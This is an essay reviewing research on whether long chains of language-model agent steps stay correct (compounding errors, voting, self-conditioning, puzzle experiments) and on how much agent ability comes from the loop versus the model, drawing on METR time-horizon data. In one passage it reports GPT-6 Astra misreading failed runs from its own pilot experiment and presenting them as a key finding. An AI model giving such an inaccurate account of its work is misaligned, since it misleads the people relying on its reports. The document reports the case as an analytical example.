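The theorems about unlimited programs don't strictly apply to an agent with a fixed model, fixed storage and a limit on its running time, but its behavior may still be very hard to predict. Even one call to a model can be too hard to check exhaustively, because nobody can try every text that fits in its context window. This difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

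Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from undecidability that misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with human values, is inevitable. Undecidability can't establish that by itself. No program can identify every program that never makes a payment, but many such programs exist, and many are easy to recognize. Whether a particular AI system is misaligned depends on how people built and trained it.

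The theorems rule out a perfect checker for all the programs a general-purpose agent might write. Better AI won't change that, because the proof applies to any checker, however clever. A shopkeeper who lets her agent run code should therefore expect to reject some harmless programs or to rely on limits like the bank's.

They also don't help show that a system is autonomous. The Goldbach program is unpredictable in the sense that nobody knows whether it will ever pay, but it only counts upward and doesn't respond to anything around it. The robot lawnmower is autonomous even though it is easy to predict.

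## Whether long chains of model steps stay correct

The proofs that a language model can run any program assume that it carries out every step correctly, but models in ordinary use make mistakes. A shop agent that takes ten seconds per pass goes through its loop about 8,600 times a day, and any pass could introduce a mistake.

Some people who accept the theorems expect errors to accumulate until every long run of such an agent fails. Others expect engineers to catch enough errors to keep the agent going. Experiments can settle this disagreement, which the theorems leave open.

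### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*n*. With 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

You can also ask how long a run can be before the chance of a perfect one drops to some level *s*. Setting *p*^*n* equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives

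*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the model's *horizon length*. For an even chance, *s* is 0.5.

| Errors per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 6,931 |
| 7 in 10 million | over 99.9% | about 1 million |

The shop agent's loop runs about 3.15 million times a year, so it would need an error rate of about 2 in 10 million passes to have a 50% chance of a year without errors.

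Sinha and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion from the same formula that a gain that looks small on a test of single steps can make the horizon much longer. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes it ten times as long.

The tests on Gemini and Llama 4 avoided the problem because the models were given only prompts that the researchers had already checked. A shop agent reads new text at almost every step, and nobody can check all its answers beforehand.

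### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

Yann LeCun has used this formula to explain why language models produce nonsense. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that every token has some probability of taking the model out of the set of reasonable answers. If those errors are independent, the chance that an answer stays reasonable falls exponentially with its length. He called independence "a very strong assumption". He thinks companies can train a model to do well on most of the questions people ask, but can't cover the far larger number of other possible prompts. He would prefer systems that plan an answer before putting it into words.

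The algebra is correct, so any dispute must be about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

In ordinary text, tokens are clearly not all equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens depend much on distant context. Most of the rest follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. If a 1,000-token answer contains 90 hard tokens with a 1 percent error rate and the other tokens are always right, the chance of a perfect answer is about 40 percent. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1 percent error rate, the chance would be about 0.004 percent.

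Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that the number of hard decisions grows more slowly than the text, and may even stop growing, so that reliability levels off. They base this on other people's studies, and nobody had measured all the quantities on one benchmark. The argument is plausible for a long essay that develops a single idea, but less so for a shop, where each day brings new customers and so about as many hard decisions as the day before.

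Long runs can do better or worse if errors at different steps are not independent. Suppose a model gets every step right in 99 runs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other. Its accuracy per step is 99 percent, and so is its chance of a perfect run of any length. But errors can also make later errors more likely, and long runs then do worse than the model's accuracy on its first step would suggest.

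The third assumption matters most for agents. A model can notice that a total is wrong and correct it a few lines later. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. Let *e* be the chance of going off track at any step, and *r* the chance of getting back. After *n* steps, the chance of being on track is

*r*/(*e* + *r*) + *e*/(*e* + *r*) × (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is zero, this is LeCun's formula, (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 percent and *r* is 10 percent, the second term soon becomes negligible and the chance levels off at about 91 percent, whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a million.

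But the agent would have gone off track about 9,000 times in those million steps. That may be acceptable if the errors are wrong stock counts, which someone can correct. A payment to a swindler is much harder to reverse. So whether recovery is enough to make a long run succeed depends on which mistakes the agent can undo, as well as how often it notices them.

A program that checks each step makes it much easier to recover from errors, because the model can discard a rejected step and try again. Miranda's example is the checker in the proof language Lean, which rejects any proof with an invalid step. Very long chains can therefore be free of errors, at least where a program can reliably check each step.

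### What voting can and can't fix

An engineer without a checker can ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each answer is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the system takes a majority of seven. The majority is wrong only if at least four answers are. There are 35 ways to choose four answers out of seven, so the probability is

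35 × 0.01^4 × 0.99^3 + smaller terms ≈ 3.4 × 10^−7

or about 3.4 in 10 million. A million steps then all succeed with a probability of about 71 percent. Without voting, the probability is about 1 in 10^4,365. Seven times the computing turns a hopeless task into a likely success.

The calculation holds only if errors in the seven answers are independent. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, something about the question makes every copy of the model give the same wrong answer. No number of extra votes would correct those steps, so the chance of getting every step right would fall to one half by about 6,900 steps.

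Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, from errors due to missing knowledge, which don't. Voting among copies of a model corrects slips but not missing knowledge. For example, if a supplier changed its bank account last week and nobody told the agent, seven copies of the model will all choose the old account.

### The puzzle experiments

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task without changing the method.

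Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They analyzed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Near the size at which they failed, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

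A constant error rate fits these results poorly. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few examples in training. If so, a model's error rate depends on how familiar the task is, and no single value of *p* describes the model.

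*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but the models still scored zero on them. This objection is correct, but it doesn't cover the 11-move puzzle, which has a solution.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, but most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but not wrong moves in the middle of a solution.

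In the most useful test, Lawsen asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models could write a short function that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The function took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while a list of all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but reported very high accuracy.

Critics can reasonably reply that writing a program is a different task from carrying out each step. But for an agent that can run code, writing a program is usually the better method. The model has to get a few thousand tokens right, and the computer then makes 32,767 moves without error. This shortens the chain the model has to get right, but only when the work follows a procedure that someone can write down. A program can total the day's sales, but it is harder to write one that decides how to answer an angry customer.

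### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tried to separate planning from carrying out a plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any working.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have left that chance at 86 percent after 15 turns, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went along.

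To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers in the conversation with a mixture of right and wrong ones. They then tested the model at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The model made more errors when the history contained more errors. Very large models were almost perfect when the history was correct, but also did worse after wrong answers. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

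Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent and makes accuracy fall faster than it otherwise would. But the effect disappeared when the researchers let Qwen3 models write out their working at each turn. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the context also reduced the effect in models that didn't write out their working. The people who train the model and build the scaffold can therefore partly control the decay.

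The researchers also measured the longest sum that each model could do in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without any working could add no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. A sum is an easy case, since the model can add the numbers in any order. But companies have released much stronger models since 2025, so these lengths are more useful for comparing the models than for measuring what AI can do now.

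### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that doesn't write long working. For each move, their system did the following:

1. It gave several copies of the model the general strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move.
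2. Each copy returned the next move and the position after it.
3. The system threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It went on asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
5. It passed the winning position to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

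1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The model's error rate was roughly one in 1,000. With a lead of three, a wrong answer should win about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle. The system solved it with no errors.

Longer tasks need a bigger lead, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By this formula, a model with a 1 percent error rate and a lead of four would complete a million steps about 99 percent of the time, using just over four votes per step on average.

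Voting on each move separately was important. If a model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong had to write 1,000 moves in one answer, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would have to generate a great many long answers before two perfect ones agreed. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the length of the sums that models could do in a single answer.

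Errors were not fully independent even in this uniform task. With independent errors, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers helped, because they were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. In a different task, a step like that could go wrong and end the run.

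As in the Gemini test, each call starts afresh. This prevents self-conditioning but makes recovery harder. If a wrong position had won a vote, later calls would have had no earlier record to compare it with. *LEAD* (2026), which also ran Hanoi and a checkers puzzle one isolated step at a time, examines this weakness and calls it the "no-recovery bottleneck".

### Arithmetic in a loop

Qiao and colleagues, who proved that agents can be Turing complete, also tested whether a loop without voting or a checker helps in practice. They wrote 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one setup, the model received the whole expression and answered in a single response. In the other, it handled one operation per round. The model chose an operator, a tool fetched the numbers on either side, the model calculated the result, and another tool put that result back into the expression.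 The expression 15/5 + 19/3 takes three rounds and six calls to the model.

The results for GLM4.5-air, the largest of the three models tested, were:

| | Single response | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Format errors and cut-off answers | 11 | 90 |

The loop removed nearly two-thirds of the mathematical errors but gave the models more chances to break the required format or run out of tokens. It helped most on long expressions. At 30 operators, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for GLM4.5-air, 23 for Llama3.1-8B and 18 for Qwen3-8B. On short expressions, it sometimes only matched a single response or did worse, because every extra call can fail.

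The comparison wasn't quite equal, because a single response could use at most 1,024 tokens, while the loop could use up to 512 on every call. The 1,024-token limit probably explains little of the difference for GLM4.5-air, since format errors and cut-off answers together account for only 11 of the single-response failures.

Working through all the expressions in the loop would take 28,200 calls, and 216 expressions failed, or roughly one failure per 130 calls. At that rate, an agent would have a 50% chance of completing about 90 calls without a failure. A loop alone can therefore make a model more accurate but still leave it far too unreliable for a million steps.

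### Why puzzles say little about running a shop

Voting on a Tower of Hanoi move is simple because the strategy allows only one right answer, so the system can count exact matches. But seven good replies to a complaint will probably all be worded differently. A person or a model then has to decide which ones mean the same thing, and a model can get that wrong too.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the method in their main experiment, so it tested only what they call *execution*, carrying out a strategy, and not *insight*, coming up with one. They got promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that divides the problem into steps itself, but multiplication still has a single right answer. An agent running a shop has to decide what the next step is, and often whether there is a problem at all. If sales fall, it might use voting to answer a hundred small questions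 about advertising correctly when the real cause is a broken checkout page.

A Tower of Hanoi position also contains all the information needed for the next model call, whereas a remark in a customer's email from March may matter in November. Because the researchers knew the right move at every step, they could measure the error rate on a sample and calculate how many votes they needed, which nobody can do for decisions whose results take months to appear.

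But puzzle scores can also make long tasks look harder than they are. One illegal move fails the whole puzzle, while a shop can stay in business after a clumsy email or a late order. An agent running a shop could therefore be unlikely to get through a year without a mistake and still be likely to make a profit. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as "necessary, but not sufficient" for long work in the real world. "Necessary" may be too strong for an agent that can use a calculator to do its sums.

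Miranda proposes settling the dispute by measuring success at many chain lengths and checking whether LeCun's formula or the two-state model fits better. His test uses a strict checker such as Lean's. A version for open-ended tasks would have to work without one and also test recovery from errors directly.

For example, researchers could start several hundred copies of one agent in identical simulated shops, give them no strategy, and let them run for a week, a month or a year. On a random day, they would plant an error in half the shops, such as a wrong stock count or a false note in the agent's memory. Afterwards, people who didn't know which shops had the errors would judge the accounts and the treatment of customers by standards fixed in advance.

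If LeCun's assumptions hold, the share of shops in good order should shrink by the same fraction every month, and the shops with planted errors should never catch up with the others. If agents recover from errors, that share should level off and the two groups should end up looking alike. Rerunning the same shops with voting, and then with limits like the bank's, would show how much each helps. Simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones, so the researchers would also need some real shops whose owner is willing to lose a little money.

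## How much of an agent's ability comes from the loop and how much from the model

In the spring of 2023, a program called AutoGPT became the most popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It accomplished almost nothing, although it was as universal as any agent on sale today. It had a loop, tools and a memory where it could save text and fetch it later, which made it Turing complete in the same sense as a laptop.

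Agents have become much better since then without becoming more universal. The improvement must have come from better loops, better models or both.

### AutoGPT's cycle

Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, built AutoGPT around GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program then repeated these steps:

1. GPT-4 divides the goal into tasks and puts them in order.
2. It chooses a command for the first task, such as a web search.
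3. The program carries out the command and saves the result in a memory outside the model.
4. GPT-4 compares the result with the goal, adds or corrects tasks, and reorders the list.

BabyAGI, a close relative, was simpler still. Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, describes its steps, which amount to this:

```
repeat forever:
    task   = first item in tasks
    result = model(goal, task, related results in memory)
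    memory = memory + [result]
    tasks  = model("add new tasks and reorder", goal, result, tasks)
```

People who tried AutoGPT found that it went off on tangents, repeated itself and left tasks unfinished. Sometimes it chose a command called `do_nothing` again and again. A few users found it useful for market research, but GPT-4 could do most of that in an ordinary chat.

BabyAGI's code shows how an agent like this can drift from its goal. If every finished task leads to two new ones, 101 tasks are waiting after 100 cycles. Only the model's judgment in the last line of the loop keeps that list relevant to the goal. The loop can also fetch a record of finished work, but the model has to recognize when it is about to repeat that work.

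### What people concluded in 2023

Enthusiasts blamed the scaffold, which was only weeks old, and nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes for its memory and lack of focus. They reasoned that once an agent could reliably complete small tasks, it could combine them into larger ones, and those into still larger ones.

Some skeptics blamed GPT-4 rather than the loop. They thought that a model good enough to be an agent would work in almost any simple loop, and that changing the loop would not make a weaker model good enough. They also thought that if larger and larger models kept failing in the same way, the problem was probably with language models in general. Other skeptics already believed that language models lacked something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect.

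The argument from universality implies only that some program would be a capable agent, so AutoGPT's failure didn't refute it. The failure was evidence against the view that existing systems were already capable agents. It was weak evidence about whether people could build one with known methods, because it was one failure with one model.

If the loop was the problem, a better loop should have turned GPT-4 into a good agent, but if GPT-4 was the problem, a better model should succeed even in a simple loop.

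### How METR measures the length of a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scale that rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has used this scale to measure models released since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works like this:

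1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
2. It tries the model in several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one.
3. It runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger set. Programs score the attempts, and people check any that look like cheating.
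4. It fits a curve to the results.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

A model can be less reliable on shorter tasks than its 50% time horizon suggests. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 14.5 hours, but an 80% chance only for tasks that take them 63 minutes. If the model made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would have been about 4.7 hours.

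The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving an agent shorter jobs is therefore not enough to make it reliable, because it will still fail at some of them every time.

In a note on the limits of the "time horizon" measure, METR (2026) defines it as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The name is misleading, since a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

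The people METR times also come to each task with little background, like a new freelancer, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. A year of running a shop is partly like that, since most orders have little to do with each other, but a decision about stock in November may depend on what sold in March.

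### From four minutes to a work week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | |

The Opus 4.6 figure is lower than February's because METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake in March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because few of the tasks were very long, many of those had only estimated human completion times, and the model could do nearly all of them. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March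 that already looked too low.

METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The work-week figure comes from that update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year.

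A reanalysis helps show how far to trust these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The time horizon rose about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and the rise is still 24-fold if we leave out the part below 30 minutes.

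*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The exact length of task that a model can do is therefore much less certain than the fact that it has grown enormously.

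### Work that needs judgment

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in its November update METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

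Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

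*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model can replace two-thirds of an employee, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back each of those pieces of work. But they had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

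In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The scaffold ran the experiment and returned the results properly, but Astra misread them. A better loop might have added a second check, but someone or something would still have had to recognize the mistake.

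Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Better models, better tools and a greater willingness to delegate could all have contributed, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the speedup comes from the model and how much from the loop.

### One model in different loops

Researchers can find out how much the loop contributes by changing the scaffold while keeping the model the same. In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and compared the results with those from its own default scaffolds.

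One of the defaults, ReAct, is about as simple as a scaffold can be. The agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats, as in the loop from the first section. The other, Triframe, has an adviser consider strategy before every action. Neither commercial product gave a longer horizon than METR's scaffolds.

The ReAct design was already on Konwinski's list in April 2023, alongside AutoGPT. METR's version surely has better tools, but it runs the same cycle and lacks AutoGPT's list of tasks. So the skeptics were largely right to blame GPT-4 rather than the loop. Their condition for giving up on language models was that later models keep failing in the same way, which has not happened.

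Some programmers object that METR's setup understates what scaffolds can do, because in practice they combine several models, prepare their code so that agents can navigate it, and supply reference material. The objection is reasonable because METR's tasks are self-contained and give a scaffold little chance to benefit from such preparation. METR had also tuned its own scaffolds on similar tasks, so it was comparing good loops with each other. A shop agent that needs three years of customer records might benefit much more from a better way of searching them.

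Whether an agent has a loop at all makes a big difference, as Qiao and colleagues' tests on long arithmetic expressions showed. Tools also mattered in Anthropic's robot tests. A model that couldn't open or edit files would fail most programming tasks, however good it was.

An agent needs to see the results of its actions and be able to act again. At least on self-contained tasks, a loop that provides this seems to add a lot to the agent's ability, but more elaborate scaffolds may add little beyond that.

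### Similar loops with different models

Changing the model has had a much larger effect. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But even if better scaffolds had doubled the horizon, the models would still account for a 90-fold increase.

Two Claude models released less than three months apart also differ, at roughly 5 and 12 hours, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

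Published benchmark results are often hard to interpret because the model and the scaffold changed together. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favorable conditions. Preserving the reasoning is fair if customers get the same feature, but the chart can't show how much of the gain came from Astra and how much from the adapter.

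Training makes it even harder to divide the credit between the model and the loop. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent speed-up to spending on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies can run this training inside a loop with tools. The model then learns to read error messages, check files and try again, which makes the loop more useful.

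If a shop agent sends an order and the supplier's website returns "item discontinued", every scaffold in this section would pass that message to the model. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar failures looks for a replacement, while one without that practice may send the same order again. The improvement is in the model's weights, but it is only useful when a loop returns the error to the model and lets it act again.

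The same training may explain why agents are weaker at work that needs judgment. Such training is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Agents also get the clearest feedback from the loop in those fields while they work. A programming agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but an agent doing research has no comparable way to find out that its idea is dull.

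### What a shared property can explain

AutoGPT and a 2026 agent are both Turing complete, so Turing completeness can't explain why the 2026 agent is so much better.

Millidge compares a scaffolded model to a computer, and in his terms engineers kept the layout (the scaffold) and replaced the processor (the model). Lewandowski and colleagues would call the difference between the two models programmability, since the newer one needs only an ordinary instruction to do what nobody could get GPT-4 to do. Because errors accumulate over long tasks, a small improvement in a model's accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it completes.

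Turing completeness might still be necessary for an agent's ability, even if it doesn't explain the differences between agents. The results above can't show whether it is, because all the agents had it.

No benchmark could show that an agent needs to be Turing complete. Any test that finishes uses a limited amount of memory, so an agent with exactly that much fixed storage would get the same score without being Turing complete. A benchmark can show that an agent needs a notebook of a certain size, or needs to run code, but not that it needs unlimited memory.

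### Measurements that would separate the two

The most direct experiment would test every combination of several models and several loops. Researchers would put GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold and a 2026 model in AutoGPT's original code, then give every agent the same tasks, tools and token budget. Two invented sets of results, given as the share of tasks completed, show what they might learn.

| | Case A: 2023 loop | Case A: 2026 loop | Case B: 2023 loop | Case B: 2026 loop |
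|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 model | 60% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

In case A, the new model adds 55 or 60 percentage points and the new loop adds 5 or 10, depending on which is changed first, so the model clearly contributes more. In case B, neither helps much without the other. Changing the model first adds 5 points and then changing the loop adds 60, while changing the loop first adds nothing and then changing the model adds 65. The total is 65 points in either order, but there is no correct way to divide it between the model and the loop.

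METR's comparison suggests that programming is closer to case A, since new models did well in an old design. The same may not hold for a shop, where finding the right record may matter more. The experiment should include shop tasks, as well as tasks like Epoch's that people have to grade.

It should also report success on each task, not only each agent's time horizon. Because of the flat stretch that Fithian found, a scaffold that raises a weak model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 may improve the model less than one that raises a strong model's from 5 hours to 10.

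A company could distinguish the effect of practice with loops from other improvements by training two copies of the same model. It would train one on tasks inside a loop and the other, with the same amount of computing power, on problems answered in a single response. If the first copy did much better as an agent but no better on single questions, its advantage would come from having learned to use the loop. Outside researchers would have trouble running this experiment because companies rarely release a model from before that stage of training.

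In a final set of tests, researchers could remove parts of the loop by withholding the results of actions, forbidding the agent to run code, or limiting its saved notes to ten pages, then one page, then none. If a shop agent did as well with one page as with ten, a lack of memory would not be limiting its performance. If its performance collapsed below ten pages, the researchers would know roughly how much it needed to write down, which they can't infer from Turing completeness.
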